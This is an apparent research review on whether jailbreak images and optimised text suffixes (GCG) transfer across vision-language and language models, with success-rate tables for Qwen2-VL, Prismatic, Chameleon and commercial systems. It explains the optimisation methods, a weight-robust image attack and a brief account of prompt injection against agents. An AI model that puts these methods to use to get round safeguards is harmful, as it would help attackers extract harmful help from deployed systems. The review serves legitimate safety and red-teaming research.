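The checkpoint experiment resembles fine-tuning a finished VLM. According to *Learn from Downstream and Be Yourself in Multimodal Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), developers typically train the connector and language backbone and freeze the encoder. Continued training of the Prismatic models changes the same two parts. The checkpoint results suggest that a jailbreak image made on a public model would still work to some extent on a lightly trained copy, but less well as training continues.

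A study of Qwen2-VL assumed an attacker with full access to the public base model and no knowledge of the fine-tuned copy. The researchers fine-tuned the versions with 2 and 7 billion parameters on two datasets. OmniAlign-V contains 205,000 images with questions and detailed answers, and is meant to bring a model's answers closer to what people prefer. The Multi-Image Safety dataset has 3,927 examples that include written reasoning about safety, and training on them strengthens a model's refusals.

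The researchers compared an ordinary image attack with a new one, which optimises an image to keep working when the model's weights shift slightly and combines it with a guiding text prompt. They tried both on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. On copies of the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for safety, the attack success rates (ASR) depended strongly on which weights the fine-tuning had changed:

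| Parts changed by safety fine-tuning | Ordinary image attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 85–99% | 99.68% |
| Language backbone | 41–71% | 93.08% |
| Language backbone and connector | 43–65% | 92.63% |
| Language backbone and encoder | 0% | 89.23% |
| All three | 0% | 86.54% |

The ranges cover four limits on how far the ordinary attack could change the pixels. Loosening the limit had no consistent effect on transfer. Compared with images made under the loosest limit, images made with no limit transferred less well on the larger model and better on the smaller one.

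In the researchers' figures, the ordinary attack's transfer was negligible only for copies in which fine-tuning had changed the encoder, although they summarise it as negligible overall. When the encoder was frozen, as is usual in fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on 41 to 71% of requests on the larger copies and on 24 to 52% on the smaller ones.

The most informative comparison is between two fine-tuned copies, one with a changed backbone and one with a changed backbone and encoder. The ordinary attack's success rate was at least 41% on the first and zero on the second, and the only planned difference between them was whether the encoder was also trained. The 2-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. In the Prismatic experiments, transfer failed in some cases even though all the related models had the same encoder. An unchanged encoder therefore seems necessary but not sufficient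 for an ordinary image attack to transfer to a closely related model, although the evidence that it is necessary comes from one model family and one small fine-tuning dataset.

Training the connector along with the backbone made little difference. On the larger model, the success rates with and without connector training differed by less than 6 percentage points at every limit on pixel changes. This is consistent with the inference that Schaeffer and colleagues drew from two-stage training, because 3,927 examples may barely change a connector that is already trained. But it shows that a connector can be trained somewhat further without blocking transfer.

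### What the success rates count

For the 86.54% on the fully fine-tuned copy, the researchers counted an answer as a success if it contained the affirmative opening that the attack aimed for and no refusal phrase. No judge assessed whether the rest of the answer was harmful. The researchers also reported a non-refusal rate, which counts every answer without a refusal phrase.

The two rates diverged widely on a copy of the larger model whose language backbone alone had trained on the general dataset, OmniAlign-V:

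| Input | Base model, ASR | Base model, non-refusals | Copy, ASR | Copy, non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | not reported | 0.38% | not reported | 45.38% |
| Ordinary attack, tightest limit | 84.68% | 96.79% | 3.53% | 91.03% |
| Ordinary attack, loosest limit | 97.18% | 99.87% | 35.38% | 90.26% |
| Ordinary attack, no limit | 98.78% | 99.04% | 13.72% | 75.77% |
| New attack | 99.68% | 99.68% | 99.42% | 99.42% |

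Fine-tuning on harmless material had badly weakened the model's refusals. With no attack, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from less than 1% to 45%. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned copy's many non-refusals under the ordinary attack come mostly from this general loss of safety and only slightly from the image.

The baseline does not fully support that conclusion. The loss of safety accounts for the first 45 points of the non-refusal rate, but the rate was between 76 and 91% with the ordinary images, and the additional 30 to 46 points need another explanation. The images may have made the copy comply without using the intended opening, or write nonsense. An unaltered picture might also have had some of the same effect. Fewer refusals may not mean more harmful answers. In Chen and colleagues' results for Qwen-VL-Chat, an older model from the same developer,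 refusal phrases became rarer but the answers did not become more harmful.

A judge that assessed the content could tell these possibilities apart. Without one, the ASR may understate transfer and the non-refusal rate may overstate it. Understatement is a real risk because, on the Prismatic models with extra data, the image made answers much more harmful without making the target wording much more likely.

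The researchers also measured toxicity, which does depend on content. They gave the fully safety-tuned copy of the larger model 1,225 beginnings of text chosen to provoke toxic continuations, and two automatic classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify, assessed the results. In this test they used the images alone, without the guiding text prompt. These are the shares of continuations that the classifiers rated toxic in at least one way:

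| Input | Perspective API | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 15.11% | 5.35% |
| Ordinary attack | 8–11% | 1–4% |
| New attack | 58.18% | 49.46% |

The ordinary images made the copy's output less toxic than with no attack, which is consistent with their success rate of zero on this copy. The new attack raised toxicity by 43 or 44 points, depending on the classifier. This is good evidence that an image optimised on the base model can strongly affect a copy even after safety fine-tuning has changed every part of it.

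The toxicity of 49.46% and the ASR of 86.54% come from the same copy. The toxicity figure is the share of continuations that were toxic with the image alone. The ASR is the share of harmful requests that received the intended opening with the image and the text prompt together. Neither measures how often the copy gave usable help with a harmful request, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues' judge looked for, because a toxic continuation can be merely insulting and an answer can open by agreeing and then contain nothing useful.

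The text prompt accounts for a large part of the difference. When the researchers left it out, the new attack's success rate on this copy fell from 86.54% to 17.69%. The prompt alone succeeded on 1.92% of requests, so the image and text were far more effective together than separately. On a copy that had trained fully on the general dataset, leaving out the prompt reduced the rate from 91.15% to 52.50%. The rates without the prompt, 17.69% and 52.50%, are more relevant to whether images transfer.

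When the researchers left out the part of the method that prepares the image for changes in the weights, the success rate on the safety-tuned copy fell to 1.92%, the same as with the text alone. Adding an image optimised only on the unmodified base model therefore did not measurably raise the success rate.

On the base model with 2 billion parameters, the text prompt alone succeeded on 90.38% of requests, so a high success rate there is little evidence that the image contributed. Safety fine-tuning reduced the text-only rate to between 5 and 9%, which makes the safety-tuned copies a much better test of what the image adds. On the smaller of these copies, the new attack still succeeded on at least 96% of requests.

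### How far a copy can drift

Ordinary images lost their effect on the fine-tuned copies of Qwen2-VL much as they did on the Prismatic checkpoints. On copies of the larger model with only the backbone changed, the ordinary attack succeeded on 41 to 71% of requests after training on the 3,927 safety examples, and on 4 to 35% after training on the 205,000 general examples. The general data reduced the attack's success more, even though the safety data trains a model to refuse. This is consistent with the attack fading gradually as training goes on. But the datasets differ in content as well as size, and a copy trained on the general dataset may simply begin its answers differently, which would lower the ASR without making the answers safer.

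The new attack, with its text prompt, lost much less. It succeeded at least 86.54% of the time on every copy, regardless of the dataset or which parts of the model the researchers had fine-tuned. The fading is therefore a property of images optimised on a single fixed set of weights, and an attacker can partly counteract it. The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance, so an image that works on all weights near the base model's will also work on copies that stay within that range. "Highly similar" would then mean close in weights, though nobody has tested whether this also explains the failure on the two-stage Prismatic model.

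However, the copies had not changed very much. The larger of the two datasets is less than a third the size of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. It has more examples than the extra training of the 1.25-epoch Prismatic checkpoint and fewer than that of the 1.5-epoch checkpoint, and ordinary images also transferred best to those two checkpoints. The comparison is rough because the models differ and a developer can train on a small dataset several times. The researchers note that real fine-tuning often uses millions of examples, and their results do not show whether the attack would survive that much training.

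The method also worked within the newer Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL generations, which suggests that it does not depend on a peculiarity of Qwen2-VL. But images made on Qwen2-VL transferred poorly to its direct successor, Qwen2.5-VL, and to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A fine-tuned copy starts from the exact weights on which the attacker optimised the image, whereas a new generation has its own pretraining.

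## Chameleon, a model that turns images into tokens

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from adapter-based models. The failure on the two-stage Prismatic model suggested that the connector might be the cause. Chameleon, an early-fusion model that Meta released in 2024, has no connector, so it can be used to test this. If image jailbreaks also fail to transfer between Chameleon models, the connector cannot be the whole explanation.

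In October 2024, researchers published what they describe as the first image attacks to use gradients through an entire model that turns images into tokens. Their images jailbroke Chameleon, but they report that the images did not transfer across models.

### From pixels to tokens

Chameleon turns images into tokens much as a text tokeniser cuts a sentence into pieces and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed vocabulary. According to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a tokeniser inside the model encodes each image as 1,024 tokens. These join the user's text tokens in one sequence.

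Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, set out how such tokenisers work. An encoder first turns the image into a fixed number of vectors, h₁ to h_T, where T is 1,024 for Chameleon. The tokeniser also has a codebook, a list of K vectors e₁ to e_K that it learned in training. It replaces each of the image's vectors with the nearest codebook entry:

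qᵢ = the k for which ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖ is smallest

The number qᵢ is the token. LLaVA's connector can output any vector at all, whereas Chameleon's tokeniser can only choose from its list.

This choice blocks the attacker's gradients. Suppose the vectors have a single coordinate and the codebook has only two entries, 0 and 1. Part of an image gives the value 0.30, which the tokeniser rounds to 0. The attacker brightens a pixel slightly and the value rises to 0.31. The tokeniser still outputs 0, so nothing later in the model changes and the gradient of the loss is exactly zero. The token switches to 1 only when the value passes 0.5, and the loss then jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the attacker can't use it to work out how to change a pixel.

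To get round this, the researchers replaced tokenisation with a differentiable approximation while they optimised the image, and they tried two variants of it.

The rounding step makes gradients harder to compute, but it doesn't make a model robust. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked a VLM that combines a discrete tokeniser called UniTok with Llama 2. Very small pixel changes cut its average accuracy on three sets of questions about images from 66.9% to 10.0%. When they optimised the attack to produce a specific sentence, it also made the model caption ordinary photographs with abusive or fraudulent text.

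### Image attacks and text attacks on the same model

The Chameleon study used requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. It optimised text and images for the same objective, so the two kinds of attack are easier to compare than in most earlier work.

| Input | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5% |
| Text optimised for each request | 63.8% |
| Image optimised for each request, first variant | 71.3% |
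| Image optimised for each request, second variant | 70.0% |
| Best universal text suffix | 50.0% |
| Best universal image | 72.5% |

The test presumably used 80 requests, since all of these rates correspond to whole numbers out of 80. If so, the two image variants differ by one request. The better one beats the text optimised for each request by six requests, or about one standard error, which could easily be chance. The universal image beats the universal suffix by 18 requests, or about three standard errors, which is less likely to be chance. However, both are the best of several attempts, so the size of the gap may depend on how many attempts each method had.

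Optimising an image also took less computation, about a third as much as the text attack, even though an image has some 50 times as many tokens as the text the attack adjusted. Qi and colleagues found a twelvefold difference on MiniGPT-4, so the advantage of images may be smaller on Chameleon, but the two studies used different models and text attacks.

Without an attack, Chameleon gave harmful answers to 2.5% of the JailbreakBench requests, or about two in 80. An attack image raised this to 58 in 80, so the model was evidently capable of answering most of the requests, and the image overcame real safety training. This matters for transfer because the Prismatic models gave many harmful answers with no attack, which left open whether images optimised on them had to suppress refusals at all.

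One universal image worked as well on Chameleon as images made separately for each request, so it seems to make the model more compliant in general.

### The same images with the real tokeniser

The two variants had success rates of 71.3% and 70.0% with the approximation still in place. When the researchers put the real tokeniser back, the first variant's rate fell to 47.5% and the second's to 0%.

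The likely reason is that the approximation lets through vectors that the real tokeniser can never produce. In the invented case above, an attacker might find that the value 0.30 makes the model comply, but the real tokeniser can only pass on 0 or 1, so rounding removes the value that made the attack work. The first variant must have relied on such values less than the second, since two thirds of its successes survived.

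An attacker who runs a private copy of Chameleon can leave the approximation in, but with access to the weights they could also remove the safety training by fine-tuning. Anyone attacking a deployed system has to get past the real tokeniser, and there the comparison with text reverses. Text optimised for each request succeeds 63.8% of the time and needs no approximation when used, while the better of the two image variants succeeds 47.5%. The difference is 13 requests, or about two standard errors.

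The drop is also relevant to transfer, because swapping the tokeniser changes the model less than any comparison in the Prismatic experiments did. Every trained weight stays the same, yet one variant lost a third of its successes and the other lost all of them. Two models with identical weights can therefore respond differently to an optimised image if one small step between the pixels and the language model differs. The parallel with fine-tuned copies is loose, since rounding discards information and fine-tuning does not, but in both cases the image depends on details of one exact computation.

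It also lowers the transfer rate that can be expected. If the second model reads the image with its real tokeniser, the image loses part of its effect regardless of any difference in weights. A transfer rate should therefore be compared with 47.5%, the rate on the source model under the same conditions. The second variant cannot be used to study transfer this way, because images that fail on their own source model would be expected to fail on other models too.

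### From one Chameleon model to another

Gupta and colleagues say the failed transfer was between Chameleon models and group it with the failure that Schaeffer and colleagues found. Chameleon comes in two sizes, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, so it offers only two combinations of source and target, compared with the 870 in the 2024 study of adapter-based models.

The images failed to transfer between the two sizes of Chameleon, although there was some reason to expect that they would. Both sizes encode an image as 1,024 tokens. If they use the same tokeniser, a picture produces exactly the same token sequence for both, just as a sentence does for two language models with a common vocabulary. Zou and colleagues had reported that optimised text transfers between language models, and Chameleon receives images in the same form as text.

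Gupta and colleagues attribute the failure in adapter-based models mainly to the connector, which maps images into each model's internal space differently. That explanation does not apply directly to Chameleon, which is an early-fusion model. They suggest that the Chameleon models still represent images too differently for an attack to transfer, but they studied only adapter-based models and list early-fusion models among the limits of their work. The idea is plausible, since each model learns the meaning of every image token separately. Comparing the vectors that the two Chameleon models compute from the same pictures would test it directly.

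Some evidence suggests that Chameleon does not treat image tokens just like words. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking* ran 50 images with text through each of the two models and compared the average internal vectors at image positions with those at text positions. The difference was stable, and shifting a model's internal vectors along it changed performance on reasoning tasks. So the network keeps images and text apart to some degree, even though it processes them in a single token sequence, and findings about text attacks may not apply to image attacks. The experiment does not establish whether the two models represent the same picture in similar ways.

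Other results from Bhagwatkar and colleagues help explain how an image could fail to transfer even between models that share a tokeniser. Tokenisers of this kind come with a decoder that turns tokens back into a picture, which let the researchers see how an attack had changed the tokens. Attacking UniTok alone moved the decoded picture towards the attacker's target. When they instead attacked a whole classifier that used UniTok, the classifier gave the wrong answer, but the decoded picture still looked like the original, and the classifier labelled that picture correctly. The second attack seems to have worked through details of the tokens that carry little visible content. If jailbreak images work in the same way, another model with the same tokeniser would receive those details too, but would not necessarily react to them as the source model does.

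Changing an image's tokens is not enough to make an attack succeed either. In tests on FuseLIP, an early-fusion model that matches images with text rather than writing answers, even unsuccessful attacks changed about 125 of an image's 128 tokens. The tests involved classification rather than refusals, so they only suggest what may be happening in Chameleon.

The failure to transfer shows that image jailbreaks can be specific to one model even when there is no connector. It is much weaker evidence about early fusion as a design, because the two Chameleon models differ in size and therefore in all their trained weights, and the Prismatic results would predict failure between any two models that different. Repeating the checkpoint and fine-tuning tests on Chameleon would be more informative. If an image made on the smaller model still worked on a lightly fine-tuned copy, early-fusion models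 would look much like adapter-based ones. If it failed on the copy, with the real tokeniser used for both models, discrete tokens might make images even more specific to one model. Testing two models also can't show whether attacking many early-fusion models together would help.

Some attacks developed on other models do work on Chameleon. *IDEATOR* (2025) used a VLM and an image generator to produce pairs of text and images, without optimising pixels by gradient descent. Pairs developed against MiniGPT-4 succeeded 75% of the time on Chameleon, 82% on LLaVA and 88% on InstructBLIP. Chameleon's baseline in the JailbreakBench test was as low as 2.5%, so compliance without an attack is unlikely to explain much of the 75%, though the two tests used different requests. Each pair includes text written to persuade the model, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the image. Still, the result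 indicates that the failure to transfer is specific to a particular kind of attack, rather than a sign that Chameleon is robust in general.

### Newer models with image tokens

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares several later models that also read and generate images, and describes how their designs differ. Emu3, like Chameleon, predicts both text and images as a series of tokens. Show-o predicts text one token after another but generates images by filling in masked tokens. Janus-Pro uses one visual pathway for understanding images and another for generating them, so the tokens it generates need not resemble what it receives when it reads an image. A result from Chameleon might carry over to Emu3 fairly directly, but there is less reason to assume it applies to Janus-Pro.

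Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that developers use pretrained tokenisers in larger systems, much as builders of adapter-based models use CLIP. They altered a photograph so that UniTok encoded it like a different photograph, without using the language model, and the VLM built on UniTok and Llama 2 then described the other photograph. The altered photograph should have a similar effect on any other model that uses the same unmodified tokeniser, although the researchers tried it on only one VLM. But making a model describe the wrong picture does not make it comply with a harmful request. The Chameleon images had to change how the model responds, which depends on the network that processes the tokens as well as on the tokeniser.

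## Text attacks tested on the same models

Schaeffer and colleagues write that a 2023 text attack "heavily inspired" their study, and they describe their failure to transfer image jailbreaks as a stark contrast to that attack's success. If text jailbreaks transfer less reliably than this comparison implies, the contrast to be explained is smaller.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack that appends an optimised suffix to each harmful request. Other groups have since tried such suffixes on many more models, with mixed results. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues tried them on Prismatic VLMs, the family in which image jailbreaks had failed to transfer.

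### Searching over words instead of pixels

The loss has the same form as the one for images, with a text suffix in place of the picture. The target is only an opening sentence that agrees and restates the request. Zou and colleagues found that a model that begins this way usually goes on to answer. They kept the restatement because a suffix could otherwise make "Sure" likely by changing the subject.

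A program cannot move a word slightly, as it can a pixel. The gradient still yields an estimate of how the loss would change if a different token stood in a given place, but swapping tokens is a long jump and the estimate holds only for short ones. The search that Zou and colleagues devised, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to pick out promising swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. Suppose the estimate promises a drop of 0.5 for one swap and 0.2 for another. When the program tries them, the first might raise the loss by 0.1 and the second lower it by 0.15, so it keeps the second. (These numbers are invented.)

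This search is slower than gradient descent on pixels, and it can fail even on the source model. The text it finds may also fit the source model less closely, which could help transfer. When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four models, its success on commercial systems rose in the first half of the run and then fell, while the loss on the source models levelled off. They suggest that overfitting may explain the decline.

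A finished suffix is ordinary text, so it can be typed into any chatbot. Zou and colleagues saw suffixes transfer even to models whose tokenisers split the same text differently.

### Success rates on commercial systems

Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes jointly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third on both Vicuna models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They optimised the suffixes on 25 harmful requests and tested them on 388 others.

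| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request with a plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

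The baselines are low, so the suffixes clearly had an effect on every system except Claude 2, where all of them together succeeded on about eight of the 388 requests. The last row, which is closest to the figures people usually quote, uses a lenient criterion, under which a request is a success if any of the three suffixes worked, or a fourth made by joining them. For PaLM 2, the researchers also sampled eight answers to each request and needed only one to be harmful. Excluding Claude 2, a single suffix from the four source models succeeded on 29 to 47% of requests on the other four systems, far more than any image achieved on an unrelated VLM in the 2024 study.

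Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been easier targets because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. The models would then also be related, but through training data rather than shared weights. Training on ChatGPT's outputs can't be the whole explanation, since the Vicuna suffix worked about as well on PaLM 2 as on GPT-3.5.

### Thirteen open models

Within months, *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) found that suffixes made on Vicuna lost much of their effect on other models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) ran the fullest test in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. In that title, "universal" means transferring to every model. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), drops the word and calls the suffixes "not consistently transferable".

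Meade and colleagues repeated the GCG attack using three of Zou's group's sets of source models, making three suffixes per set. They tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They used Llama-Guard to identify harmful answers and measured how much the rate of these answers rose compared with no suffix, counting any decrease as zero. They tested on the same 25 requests they had used for optimisation, so unfamiliar requests could not explain a failure on a new model.

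Suffixes from two of the three sets transferred somewhat to MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes made only on Vicuna transferred to Guanaco-7B. Suffixes transferred poorly to OpenChat-3.5-7B. The average rise was zero on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 Chat and Starling-β. Falls were counted as zero, so no suffix raised the rate on these three models.

Gemma, Llama 2 Chat and Starling's developers trained them for safety by preference optimisation, in which a model learns from judgments about which of several answers is better. The other models' developers relied on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, or did little safety training.

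Using the preference-trained models as sources did not help. Suffixes optimised on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and suffixes optimised on the larger model failed on the smaller one. This resembles the failed transfer between the two sizes of Chameleon, but the larger-to-smaller result is weak evidence because those suffixes barely worked on the model they were optimised on. They raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three had no effect after a day of searching. The image attack jailbroke every source model in the 2024 study, so its failures to transfer were easier to interpret.

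### Refusing is not the same as resisting

Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of the plain 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on example answers, each with a different recipe. Without an attack, most of these copies looked nearly as safe as Llama 2 Chat:

| Model | Main source of safety examples | Harmful answers without an attack, average of five request sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Meta's own preference optimisation | 0.0% |
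| DistilLlama2 | Answers written by Llama 2 Chat | 0.2% |
| Saferpaca | 2,000 safety examples added to general instructions | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign | Examples generated by a plain language model from written guidelines | 4.8% |

GCG jailbroke all three fine-tuned copies within its first few steps but made slow progress on Llama 2 Chat. For each target, the researchers then took the best result from any of their other source sets. By this measure, transfer to Saferpaca was high and transfer to Llama 2 Chat was close to zero.

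DistilLlama2 is the most informative case because it learned its refusals by imitating Llama 2 Chat, yet did not acquire that model's resistance to adversarial suffixes. All four models start from the same plain Llama 2, so pretraining can't explain the difference. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference optimisation, because Meta's safety training presumably differed from these small recipes in amount and quality as well as method.

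A transfer rate depends on the target's robustness as well as its similarity to the source model. Two targets that refuse nearly every harmful request without an attack can still differ greatly in how often the same attack succeeds against them. This makes it harder to compare text attacks with image attacks when the two are tested on different targets.

Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the 2023 results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They do not say that the 2023 results were wrong. Like Schaeffer and colleagues, they explicitly leave open the possibility that transferable attacks exist and claim only that this search does not find them reliably.

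### Suffixes on newer models

More recent tests suggest that the suffixes work less well on newer commercial models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that GCG suffixes succeeded in a single attempt on 98.3% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 97.0% to Vicuna. The rate was 26.7% on Llama 3, 23.7% on Llama 2, 12.7% on GPT-4o and 1.3% on Claude Sonnet 4. A later variant of the attack did worse on all six models. The similar rates for GPT-3.5 and Vicuna are consistent with the idea that training Vicuna on ChatGPT's outputs gave the two models common weaknesses, but both are also old models with weak safeguards.

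*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives clearer evidence about transfer between related models. A prompt injection is text planted in material that an AI agent reads, intended to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The researchers optimised such text on Qwen3-4B, the 4-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and tried it on seven other models. They counted only cases in which the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B.

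| Target | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Larger Qwen3 models | about 22–36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% with text made for one task, 7.7% with universal text |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% |

They conclude that the attacks are "largely model-family-specific". The Qwen3 models differ greatly in size, and the largest here has 235 billion parameters, so they cannot have identical weights. Attacks still transferred partially within the family, whereas in the image studies a jailbreak could fail to transfer even between two models with the same starting weights. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though, because the planted instruction need not be one that a safety-trained model would refuse.

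Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which had stronger safety training, worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Similarity between the models can't alone explain this, because it is the same in both directions. Either a robust source forces the search to find stronger suffixes, or almost any suffix works on a target with weak safety training. Meade and colleagues' results fit the second explanation better.

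### The same test on Prismatic models

None of these experiments compares text and image attacks on the same models. Gupta and colleagues came closest. They used 16 Prismatic VLMs with safety-trained language backbones from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. Each had CLIP, SigLIP, or both SigLIP and DINOv2 as its vision encoder. For each attack, they optimised one suffix on two VLMs with GCG and tried it on the other 14. They did this for eight different pairs, with three random seeds, and never gave the models an image.

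The researchers optimised the suffixes on 25 AdvBench requests and tested them on the rest. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 for being both harmful and helpful, and the researchers averaged five ratings to reduce noise. The reported attack success rates are probably rescaled ratings, as in the 2024 study.

All eight text attacks transferred to at least one other VLM. Success rates reached 100% on the most susceptible targets, about as high as on the source models, but were 0% on others, sometimes with the same suffix. By contrast, an image optimised on eight Prismatic models in the 2024 study did not jailbreak any model outside that ensemble.

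The spread among targets matters as much as the maximum. One suffix scored 100% on one model and 0% on another, and that difference has to come from the targets because the suffix was the same. Suffixes also differ from each other. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that GCG suffixes vary widely in how many unseen requests they work on, so three seeds give only a rough idea of what the attack can do.

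Gupta and colleagues saw "some indication" that transfer was stronger to VLMs with the same language backbone as the sources. They judged this by eye from scatter plots coloured by backbone and did not measure the effect. The tendency would be expected, because a VLM that receives no image is in practice just its language backbone, as altered by fine-tuning. Two VLMs with the same backbone are then two fine-tuned copies of one language model, and the text attack tends to transfer between models with a shared origin, as the image attack does on Prismatic checkpoints.

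They also found little or no sign that sharing a vision component helped text attacks transfer. This was to be expected, because the encoder and connector compute nothing without an image. These components can affect the answer only indirectly, because the backbone's weights adapted to them during fine-tuning. The result suggests that those adaptations did little to block text attacks, but it provides no information about whether a shared encoder helps image attacks transfer.

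Some successful suffixes made the intended AdvBench response slightly more likely, while others drew harmful and useful answers that looked nothing like it and had a high loss. Images that partly transferred between Prismatic siblings had a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that a successful suffix overrides the model's instructions in general, rather than just forcing the word "Sure".

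### How comparable the two experiments are

Although the models come from the same family, the text and image experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Images (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Text (Gupta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Source models per attack | 1 or 8 | 2 |
| What the search changes | Pixels, by gradient descent | Tokens, by trial of swaps |
| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4.1-mini |
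| Image present in the test | Yes | No |

The number of source models is unlikely to explain the difference between the image and text attacks. Attacking more models should, if anything, improve transfer, and the image attacks used the larger ensembles. A different judge could shift the rates by a few points, but it seems unlikely to turn little or no transfer into 100%.

A more serious difference is that the text attacks were run without an image. An image adds hundreds of vectors to the input and might change how readily a model refuses, so the two experiments may have had different baseline refusal rates. Gupta and colleagues could have checked this by adding the same ordinary photograph to every request.

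The discrete text input matters most, and it is hard to separate from the difference between text and images. An optimiser can exploit details specific to one model, and it has far more freedom to do so with an image than with a short suffix. Part of the difference in transfer may therefore come from how closely each attack can fit the model it was optimised on, rather than from how VLMs process images. Restricting the image to a small set of allowed patterns, or stopping the optimisation much earlier, would help show how large that part is.

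The Prismatic models' weak refusals probably made the suffixes more successful, though they did not help the image attacks. Suffixes transfer best to models with shallow safety training. Success rates near 100% on the Prismatic models are therefore weak evidence of how suffixes perform on well-defended systems, where they have recently succeeded less than 2% of the time.

Text attacks transferred much better than images on these models, but the difference is one of degree. Suffixes still fail on many targets, and they seem to work best on models related to the one they came from. They transfer to more distantly related models than images do, including copies of a language model fine-tuned with a different vision encoder, and sometimes to other model families.

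## Why image attacks may fail to transfer

Text suffixes made on Prismatic VLMs often jailbreak other Prismatic VLMs, but images made on them almost never do. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to where the attack enters the model. They argue that different models process text in much the same way, whereas an optimised image in effect alters the internal vectors of one particular model. Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier suggested a simpler reason, that there are so many possible images that an attacker's search can succeed without finding one that works on other models. Gupta and colleagues support their explanation with a proof and a series of experiments, while the earlier one rests on a rough count of possible inputs.

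### Where an attack enters

A data-space attack changes an input that different models share, such as the wording of a request or the pixels given to an image classifier. A representation-space attack changes the vectors that a model computes from the input, without changing the input itself. Gupta and colleagues hypothesize that data-space attacks can transfer between models, but that representation-space attacks transfer only if the two models are geometrically aligned, which means roughly that the same direction represents the same thing in both.

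Gupta and colleagues class image jailbreaks as representation-space attacks, although by these definitions they look like data-space attacks because the attacker changes only pixels. They base this on how developers build adapter-based VLMs. The language backbone learns to read text long before developers attach an encoder to it, and images reach it only as the connector's vectors. Gupta and colleagues compare this to a brain implant, which acts on the brain without going through the senses.

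*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, emphasises the connector more. It argues that text enters through a shared list of tokens, while each model's connector learned its own mapping for images, so the same optimised image produces nearly perpendicular vectors in different models.

### The same function in different coordinates

The proof concerns a much simpler network, which computes a single number. One can think of the number as how strongly the network leans towards complying with a request. The network turns an input x into a vector φ(x) with H coordinates and takes a weighted sum of them, with weights w:

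f(x) = w · φ(x)

Now build a second network that does the same job in different internal coordinates. Take any invertible H-by-H matrix Q and set

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

The two changes cancel, so the networks give the same output for every input:

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

If an attacker changes the input from x to x + d, both networks output f(x + d), so the attack transfers perfectly for any d.

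Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the internal vector. The first network's output changes by w · δ. The second network's output changes by

w̃ · δ = (Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

The effects are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, and an arbitrary Q does not satisfy that.

Two dimensions are enough to see this. Let w be (1, 0), so that the first network outputs its first coordinate, and let Q be a 90-degree anticlockwise rotation. Some input gives the first network the vector (0.2, 0.5):

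| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Internal vector | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.2) |
| Output | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Output after an input change that moves the first network's vector to (1.2, 0.5) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Output after adding (1, 0) to the internal vector | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The added vector shifts the second network along its first coordinate, which that network does not use. A 60-degree rotation would have preserved half the effect, and a 180-degree rotation would have reversed it.

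### Random rotations in thousands of dimensions

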